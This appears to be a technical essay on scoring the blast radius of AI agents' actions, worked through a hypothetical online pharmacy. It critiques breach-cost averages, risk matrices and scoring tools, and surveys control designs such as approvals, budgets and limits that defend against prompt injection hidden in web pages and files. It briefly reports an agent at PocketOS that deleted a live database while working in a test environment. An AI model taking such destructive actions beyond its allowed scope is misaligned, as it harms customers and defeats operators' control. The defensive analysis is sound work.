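| Response afterwards, including legal costs and fines | $1.20 million |
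| Notifying people and regulators | $0.39 million |

IBM warns that the sample isn't random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. Some of the industry averages also come from very few organisations. About 2% of the 2025 sample, or roughly 12 organisations, were in health care, where the average cost was $7.42 million. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives $6.64 million for health care in 2026, but with so few organisations, the fall could easily be due to chance. An online pharmacy might not count as health care under IBM's definitions, which define health care as hospitals and clinics and put online shops in retail, where the 2025 average was $3.54 million.

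A fixed cost per record also assumes that a breach of twice as many records costs twice as much. The data analyst Jay Jacobs tested this in Data Driven Security's *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach*, using 115 American breaches from Ponemon's 2013 and 2014 reports. Ponemon had divided total cost by total records to get $188 per record in 2013 and $201 in 2014. Multiplying each breach's record count by that year's figure explained only 13% of the variation in cost in 2013 and 2% in 2014.

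Jacobs then fitted a straight line with a fixed cost. For the two years together, with $n$ records, the cost in dollars is

$$C = 2{,}608{,}239 + 105\,n$$

The scatter around this line grew with the size of the breach, so he also fitted a line to the logarithms:

$$\ln C = 7.68 + 0.7584 \ln n$$

In the logarithmic model, doubling the number of records raises the cost by about 69%. The model explains 51% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so this percentage isn't comparable with those for the other methods. The average error in dollars is a fairer comparison. It is $2.69 million for the fixed cost per record, $2.57 million for the straight line and $2.41 million for the logarithmic model. The logarithmic model's error is therefore only about 10% lower than that of the fixed cost per record.

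The three methods give very different answers for small breaches:

| Method | 400 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| $201 per record | $80,400 | $201 million |
| Straight line | $2.65 million | $108 million |
| Logarithmic model | $204,000 | $77 million |

All six figures are extrapolations. Jacobs's data reach only about 100,000 records, and the breaches in the 2025 report range from 2,960 to 113,620 records. IBM says the cost per record isn't suitable for breaches of millions of records. IBM also leaves out very small breaches, so the figure for 400 records is no more reliable.

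Even within the range of the data, the costs of individual breaches vary a lot. If the logarithmic model's errors are normally distributed, about 95% of breaches cost between a third and three times the prediction. For 400 records, that is roughly $72,000 to $580,000. For 1,000,000 records, the range is $27 million to $219 million, which includes the predictions of both other methods.

More recent data support the criticism. Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* uses incidents from roughly the past 15 years to test estimates based on IBM's cost per record. For breaches within IBM's own size range, it finds a 74% chance that the estimate is wrong by at least 100% and a 37% chance that it is wrong by at least 1,000%. The errors are larger outside that range. ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach* quotes Cyentia's view that one cost per record underestimates small events and "(vastly)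 overestimates large events". Cyentia recommends giving the median loss and an extreme value, such as the 95th percentile, instead of one average.

When cost grows more slowly than the number of records, adding up the cost of each export separately overstates the total. Under the logarithmic model, exporting one record costs about $2,165. If an agent exported 400 records one at a time, the running total would be $866,000, over four times the cost of a single export of all 400. The operator can avoid this by adding up the records first and applying the formula to that sum.

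### A vendor's calculator

PlainID, a company that sells access controls, uses IBM's figures to price the blast radius of an AI agent. In PlainID's *Agent Blast-Radius Simulator*, the user chooses an agent's type, identity, access and data. The simulator adds up sensitivity weights for everything the agent can reach and converts the result to a score from 0 to 100. One configuration scores 54, which PlainID labels "Severe" and prices at $3,192,000.

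According to PlainID's description, the calculation starts from IBM's average for breaches that involve stolen credentials. It scales this by the likelihood of a leak, the score and the sensitivity of the data, and sometimes adds a premium for AI that employees use without approval. In IBM's 2025 report, the average is $4.67 million and the premium is $670,000. If the likelihood and sensitivity together leave the amount unchanged, the calculation is

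$$4{,}670{,}000 \times 0.54 + 670{,}000 = 3{,}191{,}800$$

This rounds to the price shown. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the calculator takes 54% of the cost of an average breach and adds the premium.

IBM's data doesn't imply that an agent with a score of 54 would cause 54% of an average loss. PlainID chose the weights behind the score, and multiplying by the score assumes that it is on a ratio scale. The method as described also omits the number of records, so the price could be the same whether the agent can reach 400 patients or 2,000,000. It does include the likelihood of a leak. Like any measure of access, it doesn't distinguish between the agent's actions.

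PlainID calls the figure "directional, not a quote", and switching on the company's products in the simulator lowers it. The figure may help an executive see that broad access is dangerous, but an operator couldn't use it to decide whether a particular export should run.

### What people would pay for privacy

IBM's figures and PlainID's calculator include only the company's costs. To price the harm to patients, an operator might ask them what they would pay to keep their data private. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) showed that the answer depends strongly on how the question is asked.

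Researchers offered gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh for answering a short survey. One card was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases made with it to the shopper's name. Some shoppers received one card and could exchange it for the other, while the rest chose between the two.

| How the shopper got the card | Share who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
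|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card, could exchange it | 52.1% |
| Chose, with the anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose, with the $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| Received the $12 card, could exchange it | 9.7% |

All four groups faced the same alternatives. In a further group, 95.7% chose an anonymous $12 card over an identified $10 card, so the shoppers seem to have understood the offer. The effect of description order fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so it is less certain than the effect of which card shoppers received first.

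Shoppers who started with the anonymous card were in effect deciding whether to sell their privacy for $2, while those who started with the $12 card were deciding whether to buy it for $2. If every shopper valued privacy at either nothing or $2, the average value was $1.04 among those selling and $0.19 among those buying. The ratio is about 5.5, whereas Acquisti and colleagues cite an average of 2.9 for ordinary goods.

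For a leak, the selling price fits better, because the patients already have confidentiality and would lose it. But the amounts can't be applied to the pharmacy, because the shoppers were pricing only a list of what they would buy with one gift card, and they could choose what went on it. Multiplying the amounts by the pharmacy's 400 patients gives $76 or $416, which is far too low for their prescription histories.

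People may also accept low prices for their data because they don't want to think about the consequences. *Privacy and Information Avoidance* describes an experiment in which people who would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy gave their data away for small bonuses when they could avoid seeing how this affected their privacy. An operator who used those bonuses to put a price on privacy would underestimate how much these people valued it.

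### Two prices for the prescription export

The operator can still estimate the cost of the prescription export, but needs separate ranges for the pharmacy and its patients. To keep the sums simple, suppose a dollar is worth a euro.

At the low end, the recipient deletes the file and nobody sues. The pharmacy spends €5 to contact each patient and pays for 100 hours of legal and technical work at €150 an hour, for a total of €17,000. At the high end, the straight line fitted to Ponemon's data gives a cost of €2,650,000.

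The patients' range has to be based on assumptions. If each patient suffers only some worry, valued at €100, the total is €40,000. If instead 380 patients suffer harm valued at €1,000 each, and 20 lose a job or a relationship because of what the prescriptions reveal, which the operator values at €50,000 each, the total is €1,380,000. Those 20 people account for almost three-quarters of it.

| | Low | High |
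|---|---|---|
| Cost to the pharmacy | €17,000 | €2,650,000 |
| Harm to the patients | €40,000 | €1,380,000 |

The operator shouldn't simply add the two rows. If the pharmacy pays a patient €1,000 to compensate for €1,000 of harm, the payment moves the loss from the patient to the company, and adding the rows would count it twice.

The company's cost also doesn't measure the patients' harm. If patients never find out who leaked their prescriptions, the pharmacy may pay nothing even if the leak costs those patients their jobs. The company might also spend heavily to investigate a file that nobody opened. The difference is even greater for the wrong refunds, because the customers gain the €120,000 that the pharmacy loses.

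Both ranges for the export include €120,000, so they don't settle whether it is larger than the refunds. The operator can turn the calculation around and ask what price would make each harm equal to that amount:

| Action | Harm | Price at which it equals €120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Change a payment setting (action 2) | 10,000 customer-hours | €12 per hour |
| Export prescription records (action 3) | 400 patients | €300 per patient |
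| Delete a storage volume (action 5) | 180,000 customer-hours | €0.67 per hour |

Judging whether exposing a patient's prescriptions does more than €300 of harm is much easier than naming an exact price. Many people would probably say that it does, and that an hour without an online pharmacy usually does a customer less than €12 of harm. By those two judgements, the export does more harm than the refunds, and the payment failure does less. The volume deletion also does more harm than the refunds, unless an hour of access is worth less than 67 cents to a customer.

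## Combining several units in one score or rule

An operator who measures the pharmacy's actions in several units gets several rankings. To decide whether an action may run, the operator has to combine the measurements, and the method can matter as much as the choice of units.

### Five ways to combine readings

Let $x_i$ be an action's reading in unit $i$, and $L_i$ the limit in that unit.

| Rule | What the operator calculates or checks | Scale it needs | Can low readings offset a high one? |
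|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $\sum_i w_i x_i$ | Meaningful distances in each unit, and an exchange rate between units | Partly, because they leave room under a limit on the total |
| Product | $\prod_i x_i$ | A true zero in each unit | Yes, and a single zero cancels everything else |
| Maximum | The highest reading, once all are on one scale | One common scale, which can be ordinal | No |
| Any-of rule | Whether $x_i > L_i$ in at least one unit | An order within each unit | No |
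| Two-of-several rule | Whether $x_i > L_i$ in at least two units | An order within each unit | Yes, if only one reading is high |

The weights in a weighted sum are exchange rates between units, and if the weights are prices, the total is in money. Cai and colleagues' blast radius formula is a weighted sum over services, with an any-of rule inside it. They count a service as degraded if either its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points.

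Quantities can be multiplied when they describe the same harm. If 30,000 people each lose 20 minutes, the product is 600,000 user-minutes. Multiplying separate harms, such as money paid out and records leaked, would give a score of zero to an action that causes only one of them.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines the blast radius of a pair of actions as the highest sensitivity label involved multiplied by the distance between the two resources in the company's hierarchy. If both actions concern the same resource, the distance is zero, so reading a prescription database and then deleting it would have a combined blast radius of zero. The paper presents the result as a measure of structural span, not severity, so it would be a mistake to use it as a threshold for deletions.

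Taking the maximum only requires levels that can be ranked. The tool shellfirm, which warns people about risky commands, sorts them by whether they affect a single resource, a project, a namespace (a group of resources) or the whole machine. If a command matches several checks, the tool reports the highest level. A maximum has the weakness that it doesn't add up moderate harms. An action that reaches 90% of the limit in each of four units has a maximum of 0.9, the same as an action that reaches 90% of one limit and does nothing else.

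If the operator divides each reading by its limit, the any-of rule gives the same decisions as a maximum with a threshold of 1. The maximum also ranks the actions, while the any-of rule only determines which may run.

Requiring two criteria, as DORA does for most incidents, produces fewer false alarms than requiring one. Suppose each of four limits would stop 2% of harmless actions, independently of the others. A rule that stops an action when it exceeds any one limit would stop 7.8% of harmless actions, while a rule that requires it to exceed at least two would stop about 0.2%. For an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day, that is 78 reviews compared with about two.

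### The pharmacy's actions in every unit

| Action | Objects changed | Customers affected | User-minutes lost | Money paid out | Sensitive records disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purge expired logs (action 1) | 50,000,000 | 0 | 0 | €0 | 0 |
| Change a payment setting (action 2) | 1 | 30,000 | 600,000 | €0 | 0 |
| Export prescription records (action 3) | 400 | 400 | 0 | €0 | 400 |
| Issue wrong refunds (action 4) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | €120,000 | 0 |
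| Delete a storage volume (action 5) | 1 | 30,000 | 10,800,000 | €0 | 0 |

Each of the five actions ranks first, or ties for first, in at least one unit, so an operator could put any of them at the top by choosing the unit.

To apply the five rules, suppose the pharmacy leaves out the object count and sets these limits for a single action:

- 20,000 customers, or 1% of the total
- 120,960 user-minutes, or 10% of the error budget
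- €5,000 paid out
- 10 sensitive records disclosed

Dividing each reading by its limit puts all four units on one scale. The payment change, for example, reaches 1.5 times the limit on customers and 5.0 times the limit on user-minutes. With equal weights, the results are:

| Action | Sum | Product | Maximum | Any-of rule | Two-of-four rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purge expired logs (action 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Runs | Runs |
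| Change a payment setting (action 2) | 6.5 | 0 | 5.0 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Export prescription records (action 3) | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 | Needs approval | Runs |
| Issue wrong refunds (action 4) | 24.2 | 0 | 24.0 | Needs approval | Runs |
| Delete a storage volume (action 5) | 90.8 | 0 | 89.3 | Needs approval | Needs approval |

The sum and the maximum rank the actions in the same order because nearly all of each action's total comes from one unit. But that order depends on the limits. If the pharmacy allowed 100 sensitive records instead of 10, the export would fall from second place to fourth, below the payment change. If it allowed only one, the export would come first. The any-of rule stops the same four actions with any of these limits, since the export's 400 records exceed all three.

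The product can't rank these actions because each has a zero in some unit and therefore scores zero. The deletion of the order database ties with the log purge. Adding a small number to every ratio removes the zeros, but the ranking then depends on the number chosen. With 1 added, the export scores 41.8 and the payment change 14.9. With 0.01 added, the payment change scores six times as high as the export.

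The two-of-four rule blocks the payment change that causes a 20-minute outage but allows the export of 400 people's prescriptions. The payment change exceeds two limits only because customers affected and user-minutes both count the same outage. The export causes only one kind of harm, so it would exceed only one limit even if it disclosed 10,000 patients' records. A two-of-several rule works best when each unit measures a different harm and serious incidents usually cause more than one kind. DORA's thresholds fit these conditions better than the pharmacy's four units, because a serious failure at a bank tends to cost money, last for hours and draw complaints.

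Adding an unsuitable unit can spoil most of these rules. If the pharmacy included the object count with a limit of 1,000, the log purge would reach 50,000 times that limit and rank first by both sum and maximum. The any-of rule would send it for approval every night. The two-of-several rule would work better, because it would still let the purge run and would now stop the refunds, which exceed the limits on both objects and money. However, the export would still run.

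Some operators might average the readings instead of adding them. The payment change averages 1.6 over the four units, so a threshold of 1 would stop it. If the operator added six more units in which the change reads zero, the average would fall to 0.65 and the agent could go ahead, although the outage would be just as long.

An operator can also use a different formula for each kind of action. A command-checking tool listed on Socket, a site that reviews software packages, multiplies blast radius by reversibility separately for each class of command and has "no global formula". The formulas therefore don't have to convert between deleted files and, say, published packages. But the tool still turns every result into a score from 0 to 1 and gives the same kind of warning for the same severity level, so somebody has in effect decided which file deletions and other commands are equally serious.

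### Why multiplying ordinal scores is unsound

Organisations often skip the exchange rates by rating each factor from very low to very high, numbering the ratings 1 to 5 and multiplying them. Suppose the pharmacy rates the harm to each person and the number of people affected:

| Action | Harm to each person | People affected | Product with labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Product with labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
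|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a payment setting (action 2) | Low | Medium | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Export prescription records (action 3) | Very high | Very low | 5 × 1 = 5 | 16 × 1 = 16 |

With the first set of labels, the payment change is larger, but with the second, the export is twice as large as the payment change. Both sets put the five ratings in the same order, so neither is more correct, and the ranking of the two actions depends on the numbers someone chose for the ratings.

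*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists both sets among the many ways people number the same five ratings. Another of these sets starts at 0 and would give the export a score of 4 × 0 = 0, however much the prescriptions might harm the people named in them.

Real quantities can come out in the wrong order too. In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car gets 2 for the size of the leak and 3 for its frequency, a score of 6. The plane gets 4 and 1, a score of 4. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper puts the car at about 100 litres, which seems to be a slip, and the correct figure makes his point stronger.)

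Arithmetic on ranks is reasonable only if each step up the scale stands for the same multiple, such as ten times as many people. Adding the ranks is then roughly the same as multiplying the quantities. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, adds the ranks of three scales that Krisper describes as logarithmic. He rejects arithmetic on ordinal ranks altogether, but a scale with known multiples is more than ordinal. The operator has to check that the steps are equal, which for the harm to each person is as hard as setting an exchange rate.

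The best-known criticism of such scores concerns risk matrices, tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed them mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also found that when severe events are rarer than mild ones, a matrix can be "worse than useless", ranking risks less accurately than chance would.

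Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain how this can happen. Take a matrix with only two ratings on each side. It rates an event low if both frequency and severity are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Cox assumed that frequency falls as severity rises:

$$\text{frequency} = z - \text{severity}$$

Suppose $z$ is 0.75 and a value above 0.5 counts as high. An event with a severity of 0.6 then has a frequency of 0.15 and a risk (severity times frequency) of 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium. An event with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. Every medium event in this example has a smaller risk than every low one, so the matrix ranks all such pairs incorrectly, while a coin toss would rank half of them correctly.

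Blast radius does not include frequency, but a matrix of reach and harm per person has the same weakness. Reach and harm per person are often negatively related, because many of the actions that affect everybody do little to each person, while the worst personal harms tend to fall on a few. The payment change and the prescription export are an example.

Vatanpour and colleagues also looked for the problem in real data, using 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), but the matrix still put the infections they compared in the right order. The Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while the largest risk in the low class was 3. Within the low class, though, risks differed by a factor of 1,000. The matrix rated a smaller risk medium and a larger one low only after they added four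 data points generated from a curve fitted to the rest.

They conclude that organisations should keep using risk matrices, but to inform decisions rather than drive them. The test offers only partial reassurance, because it had only 12 infections and no observed frequencies in the middle of the range, where the generated errors appeared. The matrix's logarithmic categories may also have helped, since an evenly spaced scale would have put nearly all of the infections in the lowest frequency class.

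A matrix can also be coloured inconsistently, so that some red cells are less risky than some yellow ones. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports this flaw in most of the papers it covers. Cox set out conditions that prevent it. For example, every risk in the top class should be larger than every risk in the bottom class, and a small change in the inputs should never move a risk straight from the bottom class to the top. According to Krisper, for three-colour matrices with linear input scales, only one colouring meets all of Cox's conditions at 3×3 or 4×4, and only two do at 5×5.

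### The breach calculator in awesome-copilot

GitHub runs awesome-copilot, a public collection of instructions that users have written for its coding assistant Copilot. In April 2026 the collection gained a set for estimating the effects of a data breach, which includes a report template by Jiyani (2026), *Blast Radius Report Format*, and a scoring method, the *Blast Radius Calculator*. The assistant is meant to examine a company's code and give each possible leak a score made from five factors:

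$$\text{raw score} = T \times E \times P \times C \times M$$

| Factor | Values | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Tier weight ($T$) | 1 to 5, plus 0.5 for some combinations of fields | Sensitivity of the data |
| Exposure likelihood ($E$) | 0.1 to 1 | How likely someone is to exploit the weakness |
| Population scale ($P$) | 0.1 to 1 | Number of records |
| Completeness ($C$) | 0.1 to 1 | How useful the data would be to an attacker |
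| Context multiplier ($M$) | 1.2 to 2 for listed contexts | Special kinds of data or storage, such as health records or backups |

The calculator then converts the raw score to a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(100,\ \frac{\text{raw score}}{8} \times 100\right)$$

Scores up to 25 are low, up to 50 medium, up to 75 high and above that critical.

Both of its worked examples break this formula. The first is an online shop whose checkout lets anyone look up other customers' payment details, and the second is a staff database that every employee can read.

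| Example | Raw score | Printed result | Result by the calculator's own formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 4 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 1.7 = 3.30 | 66, high | 41, medium |
| Staff database | 5 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 × 1.6 = 1.68 | 34, medium | 21, low |

The printed results match dividing by 5 instead of 8, so the author may have changed the formula without updating the examples. A copy from June 2026 still had both errors. A sample results table in the same file has similar problems. It gives a leak of 50,000 people's social security numbers a score of 87, although the listed factors can't produce more than 50, and it labels a score of 28 low.

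The staff database scored low because the small number of employees offset the sensitivity of the data. The calculator then discards that score. Its instructions are to rate the leak high "regardless of score", because social security numbers are in the most sensitive tier. This is sensible, but it replaces the product with an any-of rule.

The method has larger faults than its arithmetic errors. The tier weights only rank records by sensitivity, and no reason is given for counting a top-tier record exactly five times as much as a bottom-tier one. The score also counts sensitivity twice, since social security numbers get both the highest tier weight and a multiplier of 1.6. Exposure likelihood, $E$, does not belong in a blast radius. Better security could lower $E$ from 0.9 to 0.1 and cut the score by a factor of nine, but a leak would still affect just as many people.

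The number of records has very little influence on the score. A leak of 400 records has a $P$ of 0.2 and a leak of 4,000,000 has a $P$ of 0.8, so multiplying the records by 10,000 only quadruples the score. The bands also make the score jump, since going from 999 records to 1,001 raises it by half, while going from 1,001 to 9,999 doesn't change it.

Suppose the calculator's second tier covers prescriptions. For the pharmacy's export, with complete personal details and certain exposure, the raw score is

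$$4 \times 1 \times 0.2 \times 1 \times 1.8 = 1.44$$

which converts to 18, or low. Exporting the prescriptions of all 2,000,000 customers would score 72, which is high but still not critical.

GitHub's *Data Breach Blast Radius Analyzer*, the introduction to the same set of instructions, calls the scores "planning estimates" and tells the assistant to separate them from figures that come from law. A company could use the scores to start a discussion about which leak to fix first, but it should not let an agent act on them, because which of two leaks ranks higher may depend on how the tiers are numbered.

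### Research measures from 2025 and 2026

*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* presents DamageFlow, a benchmark whose Blast Radius Score (unrelated to the calculator's score of the same name) combines four components: the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far the effects spread, and the cost of recovery. The benchmark compares the state of a simulated system before and after the agent acts, so it scores the changes the agent made rather than the agent's description of them.

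In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attackers succeeded 20% of the time against each of two agents, but one agent's Blast Radius Score was 89 times the other's. This is a good argument for measuring the extent of failures as well as counting them, because drafting a wrong message and deleting a set of customer records each count as one failure.

The size of the 89-fold gap is harder to interpret, because the paper's abstract gives neither the formula nor the weights. If the score were a plain sum of four ratings from 1 to 5, the total scores for equal numbers of successful attacks could differ by at most a factor of five, so the formula probably multiplies its components, gives some of them a wide range or allows zeros. If it multiplies four components, a threefold difference in each would produce a ratio of 81. The gap may therefore reflect a very large difference in damage or moderate differences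 that the formula magnified.

Shi and colleagues use a maximum in their 2025 survey. They define the risk of an action as

$$R = \max(r_{\text{conf}},\ r_{\text{rev}},\ r_{\text{scope}})$$

where $r_{\text{conf}}$ is the confidentiality of the data, $r_{\text{rev}}$ is how hard the action is to undo, and $r_{\text{scope}}$ is the "cascade impact scope", their term for blast radius. Scope is low if the effects stay within one user's session, and high if they can reach global settings, critical infrastructure or systems that several customers share.

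Taking the maximum of the scores, rather than multiplying them as awesome-copilot does, prevents a low scope score from hiding a serious leak. But a maximum needs a common scale, whereas Shi and colleagues describe confidentiality in bits of leaked information and irreversibility as a cost of restoration. They cite methods for measuring each, but give no rule for converting bits to cost.

Irreversibility also fits badly into a maximum, because it makes an existing harm last longer rather than being a harm in itself. Shi and colleagues give deleting logs as an example of an action with the highest $r_{\text{rev}}$, so their formula would assign the pharmacy's harmless log purge the highest possible risk. It makes more sense to multiply the harm by irreversibility than to include irreversibility as a separate value in the maximum.

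Their decision rule divides the system's trust in the agent's information and plan by $R$, and lets the action run without review only if the ratio is high enough. They try it on a real incident in which a phone assistant tapped the screen so fast while buying tickets that apps froze users' accounts. They set $R$ at 0.9 because the task involves orders and payments. Trust comes to 0.18, so the ratio is 0.2, well below their threshold of 1.2.

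The risk value of 0.9 is a judgement, not an estimate based on losses, and it almost entirely determines the result. Trust cannot exceed 1, so the ratio of trust to risk cannot exceed about 1.11, and even a perfectly trusted agent would fail. With a risk of 0.8, a perfectly trusted agent would have reached 1.25 and passed.

AURA-Eval varies six features, including scale, reversibility and the intensity of harm. Shang and colleagues do not combine these features or give any of them a numerical scale.

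This design avoids the problem of weights, but it can't rank two actions that differ in several features at once. When people checked early versions of the scenarios, they found that the features sometimes changed together even though the researchers meant to change only one. Adding up such features would count part of the same harm twice.

None of this work shows that a higher score goes with a larger real loss. DamageFlow scores changes in simulated systems. Shi and colleagues themselves chose the risk value in their case. Shang and colleagues compared their AI judges' verdicts with those of human annotators, who agreed on whether an action was safe in 66 of 84 cases. That comparison tests whether the labels match people's opinions, not actual losses.

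Weather forecasters have a similar problem with warnings based on risk matrices. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes deriving the warning levels from probabilistic forecasts, so that forecasters can check them objectively. Companies have fewer incidents than forecasters have storms, but an operator could still test a score. Staff who haven't seen the scores could rank 30 past incidents by the harm they did. The operator could then count how many of the 435 pairs of incidents the score puts in the same order as the staff did. A score that agrees on about half of the pairs is no better than guessing.

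## Choosing units and thresholds for agent actions

No unit meets all five requirements for a threshold on an agent's actions:

| Unit | Estimate beforehand | Grows with harm | Adds up | Compares kinds of action | Survives splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects changed | Usually exact | Hardly | Yes | No | With a running total |
| Customers affected | Rough | Partly | If each person counts once | Partly | If each person counts once |
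| User-minutes | Needs a forecast | For outages | Yes | Only outages | With a running total |
| Money paid out | Exact | For payments | Yes | Only payments | With a running total |
| Sensitive records disclosed | Exact, if the labels are right | For leaks | If each record counts once | Only disclosures | With a running total |
| All harm priced in euros | A wide range | If the prices are right | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |

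Pricing every harm in euros is the only way to compare all kinds of action, but it gives the least certain estimates. The narrower units are more dependable for the actions they fit:

| Kind of action | Main unit | What software can read beforehand | What someone has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | User-minutes | Rows or objects to be deleted | What depends on them, and how long a restore takes |
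| Configuration change | User-minutes | The setting, and how many customers get the change first | What fails, and for how long |
| Disclosure | People whose sensitive data leave | Rows, labels and destination | Whether the labels are right |
| Payment | Money paid out | The amount in the instruction | How much would come back |
| Message to many people | Recipients | The length of the mailing list | How much harm a wrong message would do |

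User-minutes don't measure the loss of data that nobody can restore. For such data, it works better to simply ban the agent from permanently deleting live data unless someone has tested the backup.

The software should expand group addresses when it counts a message's recipients, because one address can stand for 10,000 people. The limit should also depend on the message's content. A wrong dosage sent to 200 patients is much worse than a duplicate newsletter sent to 2,000,000 customers, so medical messages need a lower limit.

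### Readings before an action runs

Even an exact measurement of an action's blast radius can go out of date before the action runs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design in which a person sees a preview of an action's changes when approving it. The approval soon expires and covers only that tool with those exact arguments, so the agent can't reuse it for another command. But the same deletion command may match 40 rows when the person approves it and 4,000 when it runs. Many databases can guard against this by deleting the rows provisionally, counting them, and undoing the deletion if there are too many.

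The software also has to count the right thing. For the pharmacy's log purge, the number of matching rows that have not yet expired, which should be zero, is much more useful than the total of 50,000,000 rows, which is almost useless on its own.

Software can't preview a command's effects if it can't predict them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

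One solution is to make the agent's changes in a temporary copy, hold back its outgoing messages, and check the whole task before releasing anything, as in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026). In tests on 45 harmful workflows, such as reading a log that contains a password and then posting a summary of the log, checks on individual steps stopped 14 and *Cordon* stopped all 45. The comparison may favor *Cordon*, because its designers built their own versions of the competing checks. A copy can't show how many customers would lose service or for how long.

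When a measurement is missing, the operator can use the highest possible value, just as unlabelled data should count as highly sensitive. If that value is below the limit, the action can run. For example, if only 40 people have accounts on a warehouse tool, the operator can use 40 instead of forecasting how many people a change will affect. If nobody knows what a storage volume holds, the operator should assume that deleting it would stop the whole service, an assumption that would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

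Software must also store "unknown" differently from zero. If it records a missing customer count as 0, the actions nobody understands will pass the threshold most easily.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) handles unknowns less cautiously. Its system sets limits by task type, and tasks of unknown type may use every tool and get the loosest limits. That avoids interrupting unusual work, but it would be a bad rule for limiting harm.

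### One score, one unit per tool, or several limits

An operator can score every action on one scale, measure each tool in its own unit, or set limits in several units and stop an action that exceeds any of them.

The universal score has its best case in Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*. Chen prices each risky action by how much more it could plausibly cost than a safe alternative, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve. The system subtracts the price from a budget and allows the action only if enough is left. Chen compared this with a fixed cap on each action in five simulated customer-service cases:

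| Rule | Share of the agent's authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap per action | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |

The budget halved the loss at nearly the same level of freedom. This is good evidence for running totals, although Chen chose the cases and the loss model.

The results give less support to a single threshold for everything. Releasing half of the agent's authority required a budget of 289 for refunds and 6,457 for a database, or 22 times as much. The database results also changed abruptly when the budget rose from 6,250 to 6,500, which allowed the most destructive action in 53% of runs and quadrupled the average loss. Chen leaves privacy out of the score and sets a separate budget for reading data, so even this design needs a second unit.

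It is simpler to give each tool a limit in its own unit, such as euros for a refund tool and patients for an export tool. People can understand these limits and adjust one without affecting the others. But a limit in euros would not stop a refund tool from attaching a customer's prescription history to its confirmation email.

Setting limits in several units covers such side effects. Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, built a system that does roughly this. It takes some limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum payment, and restricts which tools the agent may use. It also keeps separate totals of tool calls, calls that change something or contact an outsider, and the text the model processes. The researchers tested the system against instructions attackers hid in web pages and files. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the attackers'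 success rate fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agents completed slightly more of their real tasks.

Most of the benefit came from the limits in the user's request. On another benchmark, those limits cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%, restricting the tools cut it to 5.9%, and the running totals cut it to 1.4%. The totals measure the agent's activity, which is a weak proxy for harm because deleting a storage volume takes only one call.

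| Design | False alarms | Harms it misses | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universal score | Few, if the prices are right | Harms that nobody has priced | A price for every kind of action |
| One unit per tool | Few, if each limit fits its tool | Side effects in other units | A limit for every tool |
| Limits in several units | The most, because each limit adds some | Harms that fall just below every limit | Few limits, but every tool must report every unit |

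The false alarms are manageable. If the operator loosens each of four independent limits until it stops 0.5% of harmless actions instead of 2%, the share stopped by at least one limit falls from 7.8% to 2%, but the looser limits miss some harmful actions. Upkeep is also manageable. A company with 40 tools and four units needs 160 readings, but many are always zero. For example, a tool that changes warehouse labels can't make payments, so its reading for money spent is always zero.

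### Limits and guidance in 2025 and 2026

Published limits for agents are often examples that nobody has shown to work. Obsidian Security, which sells agent security, suggests in *AI Agent Blast Radius* (2026) at most 500 rows per query, 30 calls a minute and five tool calls in a row. The pharmacy's export of 400 records would be within the row limit. An agent making 30 queries a minute could collect 15,000 rows a minute, enough for one row for each of the 2,000,000 customers in about two and a quarter hours. Obsidian Security also recommends requiring approval to read data labeled sensitive, which would stop the export if the records were labeled correctly.

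Other designs rely on the type of action. An example policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lets an agent read data, write drafts and make updates below a monetary limit, but requires a person to approve every order, payment and deletion. Under this policy, someone at the pharmacy would have to approve 40 refunds a day and the nightly purge, while the agent could read any prescription without approval.

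*Containing the Autonomous Operator* also varies the limits by environment. An agent may change a development system without approval, but needs approval to change the live one and may not delete anything there. The rule has to depend on where the affected resource is rather than where the agent is working, because PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database.

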